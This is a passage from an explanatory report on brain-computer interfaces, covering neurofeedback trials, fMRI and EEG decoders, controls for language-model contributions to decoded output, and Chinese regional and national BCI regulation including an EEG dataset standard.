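The successful amygdala trial seems to contradict this. By the end, its control group could raise activity in the parietal region about as well as the other group could raise it in the amygdala, so if a feeling of success were enough, both groups should have recovered. But averaged over all the sessions, the signal in the trained region rose by 0.19% in the amygdala group and only 0.03% in the control group, so the patients who recovered had probably spent more time watching their bar go up.

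A placebo effect is a less likely explanation if training changes one symptom but not another. Taylor, Oka and colleagues (2026), in *Paving the way for precision treatment of psychiatric symptoms with functional connectivity*, trained 68 people with mild depressive symptoms to make the connectivity between a frontal and a parietal region more negative. Participants scored 0 points if their connectivity was one standard deviation above their own starting average and 100 if it was one below, and they earned a bonus for high scores. They brooded less as the connectivity changed, but their anxiety didn't follow the same pattern. A general rise in hope should have reduced both brooding and anxiety.

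However, the study had no separate sham group, and the researchers assigned participants to schedules based on participant and scanner availability. The best results came from training on consecutive days with larger payments, and patients may find that schedule hard to keep up. In the group's earlier testing, one in six patients dropped out because of fatigue.

### Loops that close in seconds, minutes or weeks

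Neurofeedback closes its loop within seconds, because the bar follows each new image and the patient reacts to it. In *The Impact of Visual Feedback Design on Self-Regulation Performance and Learning*, Baecke, Lützkendorf and Bernarding (2026) asked nine healthy adults to bring activity in the sensorimotor cortex to three set levels rather than just raise or lower it, which is closer to what an engineer means by control. But a loop this fast controls activity while the patient is in the scanner. Plasticity is the change that remains afterwards, so software can't detect it from one image to the next.

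A feedback loop within a session can also take a minute or more. In *Modulating the sense of agency in functional neurological disorder*, patients played a game for 60 seconds and then saw how active the target region had been. The study combined this delayed feedback with a faster loop, in which the game became easier when activity rose. All the patients received real feedback, so it is unclear how much either loop contributed.

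The slowest loop runs over weeks or months, with treatment between scans. Only this kind of loop can respond to plasticity itself, because it leaves enough time for a lasting change to appear.

The makers' announced workflow is mostly of this slow kind. The Chinese text describes precise planning before treatment, "real-time navigated intervention" during it and repeated optimisation afterwards. Navigation only requires tracking the position of a coil or an electrode. The brain's response seems to enter the loop later, when a doctor uses the results to plan the next round. Yu shortens the middle step to "real-time intervention", which sounds as if the system adjusts the treatment to the brain's response from moment to moment.

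A slow loop has to compare scans of a single patient, and fMRI is least reliable for such comparisons. Suppose a doctor increases stimulation whenever activation has fallen by more than 5 points since the last scan. With the errors in the earlier example, about 31% of patients whose brains hadn't changed would show such a fall by chance and get stronger stimulation. Averaging several scans, or using hand tests as well as images, would reduce these mistakes.

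### MRI and recovery after stroke

Stroke is a natural condition in which to test the slogan, because doctors can measure hand function directly and compare it with the scans. The evidence is still limited. *The potential of real-time fMRI neurofeedback for stroke rehabilitation* (Wang, Mantini and Gillebert, 2018) identified 33 neurofeedback studies relevant to stroke, which included 651 healthy people and only 15 stroke patients.

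Sanders and colleagues then ran the first randomised, sham-controlled trial of fMRI neurofeedback after stroke. Their 24 patients had had a stroke at least six months earlier and still had a weak hand. They watched two bars, one for each side of the motor cortex, and tried to find hand movements that raised the bar for the damaged side and kept the other low. The sham group watched a recording of another patient's bars. The researchers measured the balance between the two sides with a laterality index:

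LI = (A − U) / (A + U)

A is activity on the affected side and U is activity on the unaffected side. With real feedback, the index rose by 0.09 between the first and third runs of a day. For a patient who started at 0.19, the group's average before training, that rise would take activity on the affected side from about 1.5 times to about 1.8 times that on the unaffected side.

The gain did not build up over the three training days, and the groups no longer differed once the bars were gone. When patients squeezed the force sensor a week later, the balance of activity was also about the same in both groups. Real feedback gave no significant advantage on the main test of hand function or on two standard clinical scales. Patients who had received it moved larger objects faster, but this was a secondary analysis of part of the hand function test.

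In the most interesting result, diffusion imaging showed that the left and right corticospinal tracts, which carry movement commands from the brain to the spinal cord, became more alike after real training. At one week the adjusted asymmetry was 0.089 with real feedback and 0.098 with the sham. This change could be plasticity, and patients who had learned better control also showed larger changes in the damaged tract. But only 21 patients had usable data, and the first three patients were assigned to the real-feedback group without randomisation because the sham group needed recordings to watch.

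The difference is also far too small to detect in one person. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.06 for asymmetry. With a reliability of 0.9, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.05, nearly six times the 0.009 difference between the groups. Detecting a change that small in one patient would require a reliability above 0.997.

An earlier trial in Tübingen, published in 2013, came closer to what the Tianjin partners have in mind. It used an EEG-based BCI for training and MRI to follow recovery. The 32 patients had almost no movement in one hand. In the first group, a brace moved the hand when the EEG showed that the patient was trying to move it. In the second, the brace moved at random. Both groups also had physiotherapy. The first group improved by about 3.4 points more than the second on a scale of arm and hand function, and patients who improved more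 tended to show a larger shift of fMRI activity towards the damaged side. The researchers did not use the scans to adjust the treatment.

Some researchers use near-infrared light, which measures blood oxygen through the skull with portable equipment. *Real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback in motor neurorehabilitation* describes a trial that gave 10 stroke patients near-infrared feedback and 10 a sham. Those with real feedback learned to raise activity in a motor region, and greater activity was correlated with more improvement in the fingers. In *Combined real-time fMRI and real time fNIRS brain computer interface (BCI)*, Matarasso, Rieke and colleagues (2021) gave four patients three sessions in the scanner and ten with near-infrared light. This combination would be a sensible way to save scanner time if it worked in a larger trial.

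China Daily's *BCI leap revamping China's healthcare system* (2026), which covers the EEG-based stroke therapy in Tianjin, reports no before-and-after scans that would show whether patients' brains had changed.

Even with perfect measurements, doctors would need to know which change to aim for, and that may differ from one patient to the next. More activity on the damaged side of the brain often goes with better recovery. But in patients with severe damage to the corticospinal tract, the healthy side may be compensating, and training patients to suppress its activity could make hand function worse.

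### A trial that would test the slogan

The hospitals in the innovation alliance could test the claim that brain plasticity can be measured and controlled in people who had a stroke more than six months ago, when natural recovery has mostly levelled off. Everyone would get the same EEG-based hand training for six weeks, along with magnetic stimulation and an MRI scan every two weeks. After each scan, the software would update the target and strength of the stimulation, using the patient's own scans for a randomly chosen half and another patient's results, within safe limits, for the rest. Patients, therapists and the people who test hand function wouldn't know who was in which group.

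A German trial of neurofeedback for borderline personality disorder already uses much of this design. *A randomised controlled trial of amygdala fMRI-neurofeedback versus sham-feedback* (Paret, Jindrová and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to treat 164 patients at four hospitals. The control group will receive feedback from another person's brain. The statistician also won't know which group each patient is in, and the last patient should finish in March 2027.

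The Tianjin partners would need to scan each patient twice before treatment to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. They should also choose one MRI measure in advance and predict whether it will rise or fall in each patient. A scan a month after the last session would show whether the change had outlasted the stimulation. The main outcome should be hand function three months after treatment.

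The number of patients in each group depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting, Δ:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / Δ)²

The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size. If hand scores have an SD of 10 points and a benefit of 5 points would matter to patients, each group needs 63 people. Allowing for dropouts, the trial would need about 150 people in all, which an alliance of large hospitals could realistically recruit.

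If patients treated according to their own scans showed both the planned brain change and better hand function, the slogan would have real support. If only the brain measure differed, the system could steer plasticity, but without helping patients. If hand function improved without the planned brain change, patients would still benefit, but the makers would need another explanation for why the treatment worked.

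## What joining brain-computer interfaces with AI means

In their joint plan, the Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei regulators call for combining BCIs with artificial intelligence. In a loose sense this has already happened, since most BCIs use machine learning to interpret the signal. But the phrase covers three different uses of AI, at different points between the brain and the device.

A *decoder* turns the recorded signal into a guess about what the person sees, hears or intends, such as "fist" for the stroke patient in Tianjin. A *foundation model* is a large network that engineers train in advance on recordings from many people, then adapt to each user with some of that person's recordings. They use it as the starting point for the decoder, so it adds no step to the chain. A *language model* takes the decoder's output and can turn a few uncertain words into a sentence or direct an *agent*,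 which is software that plans and carries out a task such as fetching a glass of water with a robotic arm.

None of these jobs appears in United Imaging's descriptions of its uAIFI platform, which speeds up scans and cleans up images.

Ming Dong, the Tianjin scientist linked to both announcements, talked mostly about language models. He told Li that an "affective" BCI could detect a user's emotional state and help a language model write more human-like text, while a BCI for movement could use the model's ability to make decisions to control devices more precisely. He also said joining the two technologies could address the "lack of large volumes of standardized, high-quality EEG data", which makes it hard to build a foundation model for EEG.

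A language model learns from text and contains no recordings of anyone's brain, so it is not obvious how one would help with that. Ming may have meant that the methods behind language models can extract more information from existing recordings. He may also have meant that a language model can fill the gaps left by a weak decoder, which would make it hard to tell how much of the output came from the patient.

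### Decoding a story from fMRI

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to decode continuous language. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and the team built a separate decoder for each of them, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023).

Translating scans directly into words is difficult because the blood response is slow. People say two or three words a second, and the response to each word lasts about ten seconds, so a single image contains traces of about 25 words. The Texas team therefore predicted the scan that a given sentence should produce, which is easier. The software can then search for the sentence whose predicted scan best matches the actual one. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method and explain its steps in *The Capacity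 of Thought*.

First, an early language model, GPT-1, converts each word of the training stories, together with the few words before it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. A regression then learns how these numbers affect the signal at each point in the brain over the following seconds:

predicted signal at time t = Σ_d w_d · x_(t−d)

Here x is the list of numbers for the words heard at a given time, d is the delay, and w_d holds the weights for that delay. The team used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the model doesn't fit noise. A scan has around 100,000 points, and the software keeps the 10,000 that the model predicts best.

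To decode a new scan, the language model proposes several likely next words for each unfinished sentence. The regression predicts the scan that each version would produce, and the software compares the predictions with the real scan. In simplified form, it looks for the wording s with the smallest

mismatch(s) = Σ (observed signal − signal predicted for s)²

The sum covers all the chosen points and times. The software keeps the best few versions, requests the next words and repeats the comparison.

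When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It changed "I" to "she" and matched almost none of the words, but it kept the gist. This kind of paraphrase is expected because two sentences with similar meanings produce nearly the same predicted scan. The decoder could also identify which of five short stories a participant was silently telling and describe events in silent films.

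Decoding usually loses the exact wording. In Suvakovic and colleagues' replication with one participant and three new stories, roughly 18% of the decoded words matched the original, and some matches would be common words such as "the". Using 15,000 points and the newer GPT-2 to propose the words raised this to about 20%. A better language model made the sentences more plausible but recovered little more of what the participant had heard.

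### Shorter training and new people

Few patients could spend 16 hours in a scanner to train a decoder. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, tried using decoders trained on other people. The new person and two reference people who already have decoders watch silent films in the scanner. Software learns to convert the new person's brain activity into the activity the reference people would have shown. When the new person later hears a story, the software converts the scan and passes it to the reference decoders.

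The borrowed decoders scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance with 70 minutes of films and 9.2 with 70 minutes of stories. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3, so about an hour in the scanner gave more than half the performance of ten hours. The experiment had only three participants, who took turns as the new person. Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, describes the advance as cutting training from 16 hours to one.

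Aphasia, a loss of language often caused by a stroke, can prevent people from understanding the stories that normally train the decoder. In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) transferred decoders from three healthy people to two people with aphasia, one of them severely affected. Each patient watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether the decoders could recover what a patient was trying to say.

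Easier transfer also weakens a protection for privacy. The 2023 team showed that a decoder trained on one person failed on another, and that participants could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals. The newer method still requires cooperation, but someone who agrees to watch silent films may not realise that the recording helps others decode language from her brain. Tang and Huth raise this concern themselves.

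In a much larger fMRI study with recordings from 227 people, *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a decoder for Chinese, English and French that beat the 2023 method on every measure and dataset they tried. When a decoder trained in one language was tested in the others, its output was still better than text generated without brain data. Most of these tests used three groups who had heard the same book, *The Little Prince*, so familiarity with the story might have helped. In a separate and more convincing test, with a cohort of 97 people, a decoder trained only on Chinese listeners helped identify which of 12 passages a native French speaker had heard.

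Guo works at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen, probably the one that belongs to the alliance behind uMR ShenGuan. So the alliance may already have access to people who can build a modern fMRI decoder, although the makers haven't announced one as part of the system.

Language decoders can also work on scenes that nobody has put into words. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded features of meaning from brain scans of people watching videos. Software then altered a description word by word until its features matched those from the brain. The method also worked when people only recalled the videos. It worked without data from the brain's usual language regions, so it might eventually suit patients whose language areas are damaged.

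### Pictures from a scan

Image decoders have also come to need less training data. Researchers trained a program called MindEye2 on several people and then adapted it to a new one. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) compares MindEye2 with a newer program, MindHier. Iyer and colleagues adapted a condensed version of MindEye2 for their live experiment, using one hour of scans from the participant and earlier recordings from seven other people.

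The table uses a measure based on CLIP, an AI model that represents pictures as lists of numbers. The score is how often a reconstruction resembles the original more than it resembles another picture, and guessing would give 50%.

| Decoder | Person's own data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MindHier | 40 hours | 95.8% |
| MindHier | 1 hour | 80.2% |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 93.5% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 80.7% |
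| Condensed MindEye2 at 3 T, processed afterwards | 1 hour | 72.1% |
| Condensed MindEye2 at 3 T, fastest live setting | 1 hour | 62.9% |

With 40 hours of data, the newer program is slightly ahead. With one hour, which is more realistic for a patient, the two are about equal. The last two rows also report harder tests, because Iyer and colleagues used a single showing of each picture, while MindEye2 normally averages three.

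Live decoding is less accurate than decoding afterwards because the software cannot use data from later in the session or spend hours cleaning the scans. When the software had to pick the right photograph from 50, its accuracy was 76% with processing afterwards and 36% at the fastest live setting. With only two photographs to choose between, it was right about 91% of the time even at that setting. That may be enough for neurofeedback, which often requires only detecting whether brain activity is moving towards one pattern or another.

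### Foundation models for EEG

A foundation model for EEG usually learns through masked pre-training. Engineers cut recordings into short pieces, hide some of them, and train a network to predict the hidden pieces from the rest. Nobody has to label what the person was doing, so engineers can combine recordings of sleep, epilepsy and laboratory tasks. To predict well, the network has to learn how brain rhythms develop over time and how the signal at one electrode relates to the signals at neighbouring electrodes.

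The engineers then *fine-tune* the model by adding a small output layer for the task's categories, such as "fist" or "rest", and continuing training with labelled examples. A version called linear probing takes less computation because they train only the new layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 30 foundation models and 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks, from motor imagery to sleep and emotion. Foundation models did better on most tasks. Larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, and REVE-base, the best performer on many tasks, beat its larger version.

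More data did help. The team trained the same network on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG. Across that range, average performance rose by 6.7 percentage points when the network was fine-tuned and tested on the same people, and by 4.2 points when it was tested on new people. This supports Ming's concern about scarce data, but it also shows that improving performance through quantity alone would take far more data. The amount of data doubled between five and six times across the range, so each doubling added about 0.75 points for new people. If that trend continued, another five points would take about a hundred times as much data, or three million hours.

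Labelled recordings remain important too. Chen and colleagues found that pre-training helped more when a patient had more labelled examples. It improved the final result by only 0.4 points on average with 2% of the usual labelled data, compared with 8.2 points with all of it.

This may explain why other comparisons are less favourable. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) found that leading foundation models performed best on two large clinical datasets, but that EEGNet, a simple, well-tuned network, did significantly better on a small motor-imagery dataset. In *EEG-Bench*, Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025) compared models on 11 diagnostic tasks, including epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Simpler models often performed about as well as foundation models, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

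A hospital that wants to decode one stroke patient's imagined movements would also have a small dataset, perhaps a few hundred attempts. On present evidence, EEGNet could work as well for her as a foundation model. If she wore the cap inside a scanner, the leftover interference would also make her recordings differ from nearly all the data a foundation model was trained on.

A Chinese standard for EEG datasets could make recordings from different hospitals easier to combine, but people still have to make and label them. Simulated recordings might add a little to the supply. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), for example, adds artificial fMRI scans to real ones. But a simulator can only reproduce patterns it has learned, so one trained only on data from healthy brains would be a poor guide to a brain after a stroke.

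### How much of the output came from the brain

Language models are good at producing plausible sentences, whether or not the brain signal contains any. One way to combine a decoder with a language model, used by Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, makes the problem easy to see. The software gives each candidate sentence a score:

score = Σ (brain evidence for each word) + λ × log p(sentence)

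The last term is how likely the sentence is according to the language model, and λ sets how much that counts. Suppose a patient tries to say "please call my daughter". The brain evidence favours "daughter" over "doctor" by 1.5 points, while the language model favours "doctor" by 2 points. If λ is 0.5, "daughter" wins by half a point. If λ is 1, "doctor" wins by the same margin. Both sentences are fluent, so a nurse reading "please call my doctor" could not tell that it was wrong.

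The simplest check is to remove the brain data and see whether the results get worse. Suvakovic and colleagues did this with a decoder that fed fMRI data into Llama 3.2, a much newer language model than GPT-1. The decoder picked the correct next word of a story from 100 candidates 42.9% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When the team replaced the scans with zeros, accuracy stayed at about 43%. The language model was predicting the next word from the preceding words, and the scans contributed nothing useful.

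*Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) uses random noise instead of zeros. This follows a study by Jo and colleagues in which none of the models tested did better with real recordings than with noise.

Such checks can miss subtler shortcuts. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that decoded words from 723 people using EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG records the magnetic fields of neurons with sensors around the head. The network received three seconds of signal from the start of each word. Processing all the words of a sentence together improved its accuracy by about half.

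Jayalath and Parker Jones noticed that these three-second pieces overlap. If the same stretch of signal appears in two neighbouring pieces, the network can calculate how much time passed between the two words, and therefore roughly how long the first word was. "The" is short and "yesterday" is long, so timing alone narrows the choice. They trained the same kind of network on an artificial signal that had the same overlaps but no brain activity. It identified 22.0% of words correctly from a list of 50, compared with 22.3% with real MEG.

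Replacing the signal with zeros after training would not have revealed this, because the zeros would have removed the timing information along with the brain activity. Accuracy would have fallen, and the researchers might have concluded that the network was using brain activity. Training on a fake signal is a stricter test because it shows whether a network can solve the task without any brain data.

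The recordings still contained some real information. When the network had to decode each word separately, so that it couldn't use the overlaps, it got 9.5% right, compared with 2% for guessing. These predictions were weaker, but they combined better with a language model. On sentences that a patient might need, 65.6% of words were wrong with one recording of each word and 36.6% with five. The conditions were favorable, though. The participant had listened to about 80 hours of speech, the vocabulary had only 92 words, and the software was given the starting time of each word, which a patient composing a sentence in her head cannot supply.

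Other recent control tests have been more favourable to the decoders. In *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), software decodes a few key words from EEG and a language model builds a sentence around them. Key words from the EEG gave better sentences than random ones, which suggests that the brain signal contributed something. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) tested whether context from the rest of a sentence helps match MEG recordings to the audio people heard. Context raised accuracy from 44% to 52% on one dataset and from 22% to 29% on another. The gain collapsed when the researchers grouped the recordings at random, as expected if it came from real context.

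Pictures raise the same difficulty, because an image generator can make a realistic photograph from almost no information. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) argues that much of the apparent quality of recent reconstructions comes from the generator. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on imagined pictures, describes how researchers got convincing results from randomised brain data by generating many images and keeping the best.

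Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the strength of such evidence as a ratio:

Λ = P(convincing | real) / P(convincing | not real)

A reconstruction is "real" here if it contains information from the brain. If 95% of real reconstructions look realistic and so do 90% of spurious ones, Λ is 1.06, and looking realistic is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is real. If the test is instead to pick the right photograph from 100, and real reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, Λ is 90.

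By the same calculation, Iyer and colleagues' fastest live setting gives a ratio of 18 (36% against 2% for guessing). That is reasonable evidence that the scans mattered, though some of the 50 photographs may have been easy to rule out because they showed a different kind of scene. The CLIP scores in the table above are weaker evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that such scores are too high when the decoder uses CLIP, as MindEye2 does. In one reanalysis, reconstructions scored about 75% on a CLIP comparison even though their pixels matched the originals barely better than chance.

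Using a language model to suggest words is reasonable as long as the user can see each suggestion and reject it. Patients want to communicate and may not care where each word came from, and people accept word suggestions on their phones for the same reason. But someone who can't speak or move may have no other way to object, and a language model may assign low probability to the messages that matter most to her. A good test would therefore ask people to produce surprising sentences as well as ordinary ones.

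In *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024) suggest scoring decoders by the information they recover, much as the bits-per-selection formula scores spellers. They think a practical fMRI text decoder is probably possible with better algorithms.

Mistakes matter more when the output is an action. In Ming's example of a BCI for movement, a patient might manage to signal only "left", and an agent that sees a cup on her left might have a robotic arm pick it up. If she wanted the phone next to the cup, the arm would smoothly pick up the wrong object. Ming cited no experiment of this kind. A cautious design would have the agent show its plan and wait for a second signal from the patient, which would take more time but leave the decision with her.

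### Implanted speech decoders

Electrodes inside the skull give a language model much more information. The Shanghai government's *Breakthrough in brain-computer interface gives voice to the voiceless* (2025) describes a trial by the Shanghai Yansi Institute and Huashan Hospital with ten epilepsy patients. The patients read 54 Chinese characters aloud for a total of 100 minutes while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The system learned to recognise the initial consonants and the vowels that make up the syllables. Since other characters combine the same sounds, it could then decode 1,951 of them.

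It recognised more than 83% of the initial consonants and 84% of the vowels. If the errors are independent, it would get both right in about 70% of syllables. It would then have to choose among the characters that share each syllable. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables if one ignores tone, so 1,951 characters average about five per syllable. Tone narrows the choice, but a language model has to resolve much of the rest from context, so surgery doesn't remove the attribution problem. The article gives no accuracy for whole sentences. The patients could speak, which made training easier than it would be with someone who has lost her voice.

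The best implants do far better. In a trial published in 2024, researchers in California decoded the attempted speech of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Their system used 256 electrodes and got about 97% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000. Jayalath and Parker Jones's MEG decoder got about 63% right with 92 words and five recordings of each.

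*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cautions against comparing such scores directly, because picking from a list, transcribing exact words and recovering the gist are different tasks. The man in California was also trying to speak, while the MEG participant was listening. Even so, the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. For a patient who wants to hold a conversation, a scanner is probably most useful at present for showing a surgeon where to place the electrodes.

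## What Chinese regulators decided and which uses they want to expand

Joining BCIs with AI is a small part of the plan for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei. The long passages quoted in *京津冀联合发文，事关脑机接口* (2026), from the financial site 中财网, contain only one sentence about it. In that sentence, the regulators ask for faster "cross-innovation" between BCIs and frontier subjects such as neuroscience and AI. They don't name a type of model or set a target for one. Most of the text is about making electrodes, chips and software more reliable and finding places to use them.

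### Who issued the plan

The issuing agencies are the Tianjin Municipal Market Regulation Commission and its counterparts in Beijing and Hebei. Agencies of this kind register businesses, police product quality and advertising, and oversee standards, measurement and certification. It is the NMPA, the national medical regulator, not these agencies, that decides whether a brain implant is safe enough to sell. The two kinds of regulator are easy to confuse, partly because the NMPA sits under the national market regulator.

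The plan's full title translates roughly as "Work Plan for a Stronger Cross-Regional Quality Chain in Brain-Computer Interfaces". The idea of a quality chain is that a product is only as good as its weakest part, so officials should look for problems at every supplier. Suppose a Tianjin company makes an EEG headset with electrodes from Hebei and tests it in a Beijing hospital. If the electrodes lose contact when a patient sweats, the hospital sees the decoder make mistakes, but the electrode maker may never hear about it. A regional project could bring the three together to agree on a test for electrode contact, and could pay for a better design.

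This is a routine tool of Chinese industrial policy. In August 2025, Shenzhen's market regulator published a general guide to such projects, *质量强链实施指南*, which covers analysing an industry's quality problems and planning and carrying out projects. Shanghai's priorities for 2026, in *2026年上海市质量工作要点*, include a similar project for integrated circuits across the Yangtze Delta. The plans usually give a central role to a "chain leader", a large company whose suppliers tend to follow its methods. In a 2026 call for projects, Shanghai's market regulator said it wants these companies to spread good quality management to their suppliers and offer digital tools to smaller firms.

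### The five tasks

The first task is to solve technical problems that many companies share. The regulators list dry electrodes, flexible electrodes, chips that record or decode signals, complete recording systems and fast decoding software. Dry electrodes, for example, are much easier to use at home than ordinary EEG electrodes, which need conductive gel that takes time to apply and dries out. But dry electrodes make poorer contact with the skin, so small movements cause more noise.

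The second task is quality control inside companies. According to 蔡, the regulators encourage firms to set up laboratories for quality standards and appoint chief quality officers. They also want lenders to give weight to a company's quality record, which could help young firms with few assets borrow.

The third task is to set standards. The three regions intend to help set up a technical committee for BCIs and to write rules on labelling EEG data, the accuracy of monitoring devices and the safety of products in long-term use. They also mention ethics standards but give no details or date.

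The fourth task is to build measurement and testing capacity, including what 蔡 describes as a system for measuring neural signals precisely and tracing the results. *Traceability* means that a laboratory can link its reading to a national reference through a series of calibrations. If a technician feeds a known 50-microvolt signal into two EEG amplifiers and one reads 50 but the other reads 43, a decoder trained on the first may do badly on the second. Calibration would reveal the difference before a patient used either amplifier.

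This part of the plan could help uMR ShenGuan most. A trusted test signal could show how much an EEG cap's readings change inside a scanner, and how much more they change when the gradients switch on. This is an inference, because the published passages of the plan never mention MRI. The term "complete recording systems" is broad enough to include a scanner, but the surrounding text refers to EEG.

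The last task is to widen the uses of BCIs. In medicine, the regulators want to develop BCIs for diagnosing and treating neurological diseases, restoring movement, rehabilitation training, and graded care for emotional and psychiatric disorders. They also name uses in factories, schools, homes and cars. Demonstration projects are supposed to check whether the technology is safe, effective, stable and compatible with other equipment before it spreads.

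### What the plan can make companies do

The plan directs the agencies' own work. Its verbs are mostly "support", "encourage", "promote" and "explore". The published passages contain no penalties, so a company that ignores the plan loses only a chance of support.

The NMPA's decisions are different, because a company can't sell a medium-risk or high-risk medical device in China without registering it. If the maker of the headset in the earlier example claims that it treats stroke, the maker would still have to register it, even after taking part in a quality-chain project.

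| Decision | Issued by | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| National BCI guidelines, 2025 | Seven national bodies, among them the NMPA | Sets goals for ministries and provinces |
| Three-region plan, August 2026 | Market regulators of Tianjin, Beijing and Hebei | Organises support for companies |
| Classification principles, June 2026 | NMPA | Guide how strictly it reviews a device |
| EEG dataset standard, in force September 2027 | NMPA | Recommended, but reviewers may rely on it |
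| Registration of the NEO implant, March 2026 | NMPA | Allows the sale of one product for a stated purpose |

The division of labour gives market regulators more responsibility for non-medical products. A headband sold for "better concentration" may not need medical registration if its maker doesn't claim that it treats a disease. The agencies that want to expand such uses must then also deal with false advertising and faulty products.

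### The national plans behind it

The regional plan follows guidelines that seven national bodies published in August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). The government wants key technical breakthroughs, a first set of standards and two or three industrial clusters by 2027, and two or three companies with global influence by 2030. Xinhua's *China aims to achieve breakthroughs in brain-computer interface technology by 2027* (2025) lists manufacturing, health care and consumer products as the sectors that should adopt BCIs faster, so the wide range of uses in the regional plan was national policy a year earlier.

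BCIs also appear in the outline of the five-year plan for 2026–30, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Provinces have added their own plans. *福建省脑机接口科技产业发展行动计划（2026—2030年）* (2026), from Fujian's science department (福建省科学技术厅) and five other agencies, covers emotion, cognition and fatigue as well as the treatment of brain diseases.

Investment in Chinese BCI companies has since grown. China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) cites a database in which 43 companies raised 9.37 billion yuan between 2013 and May 2026. They raised more in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Most of the companies are still doing research, running trials or making their first sales, so the investment reflects investors' expectations rather than evidence of benefit to patients.

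### The standard for EEG data

The NMPA's most concrete decision on AI and BCIs is standard YY/T 2029-2026, which covers the quality of EEG datasets for AI algorithms in BCI medical devices. The NMPA dated its announcement 24 August 2026, the day after the uMR ShenGuan launch, but did not publish it until 14 September. The timing is probably a coincidence, since *Brain-computer interface gains traction in nation* (Li, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the agency had already announced work on such a standard.

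The standard applies to datasets that companies use to develop, make and check devices whose AI processes recorded EEG. It covers data collection, processing, annotation, storage and access, according to Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). It also includes methods for testing whether a dataset complies. It takes effect on 1 September 2027, which gives companies almost a year to prepare.

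Li Shu, who helped draft the standard, told China Central Television (CCTV) in *脑机接口再迎新标准 将如何影响你我生活？* (2026) that laboratories record with different numbers of electrodes, such as 64 or 128, and label the results differently, so their files resemble texts in different dialects. He also said that some laboratories take 1,000 readings a second and others 2.

The figure of 2 readings a second is almost certainly a slip, although People's Daily Online repeated it in *这一领域，中国为全球定义标准！* (2026). An amplifier has to take more than two readings per cycle to capture a rhythm. The motor rhythms go up to about 30 cycles a second, so recording them takes more than 60 readings a second. He may have meant 200 or 250, which are common rates.

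Differences in sampling rate are also fairly easy to fix afterwards. Software can reduce 1,000 readings a second to 250, and engineers can use only the electrode positions that two datasets share. Labels are harder. In a typical motor-imagery recording, the label is "fist" because the screen told the patient to imagine a fist at that moment. She may have been thinking about lunch. If a decoder distinguishes two options with true accuracy a, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a test will show an accuracy of

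measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If a decoder's true accuracy is 85% and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be 78%. An engineer might then reject a good decoder, or spend months improving software when the problem is the labels. Wrong labels in the training data also make the decoder worse. A rule about how laboratories instruct patients and check the labels could therefore be more useful than a rule about file formats.

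Zheng Jia, deputy head of a medical-device standards institute, told CCTV that training a decoder on poor data is like training face recognition on blurred photographs, which is a fair argument for the standard. *China releases world’s first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard* (Du and Li, 2026) quotes Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who expects the standard to make decoding more accurate and reduce safety risks.

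Luo Minmin, who directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, went further, telling CCTV that a product whose data fall short will not reach the market. That may overstate the rule, because the T in "YY/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. A company could presumably try to show the quality of its data in another way. But reviewers may well expect applicants to follow the standard, which could make it a threshold in practice even though it is not a legal requirement. Luo also has an interest in the matter, since his institute co-develops one of China's leading implants and he thinks hard thresholds help strong companies stand out.

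He also predicted that patients will be able to take their training data from one hospital to another without having to adjust the interface again. This is optimistic, because even with one patient and one headset, the signals change from day to day as the electrodes shift and the patient tires, and many systems need a few minutes of recalibration at each session. A common format lets the new hospital read the old data but doesn't correct for these changes in the signals.

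### What the dataset standard leaves untested

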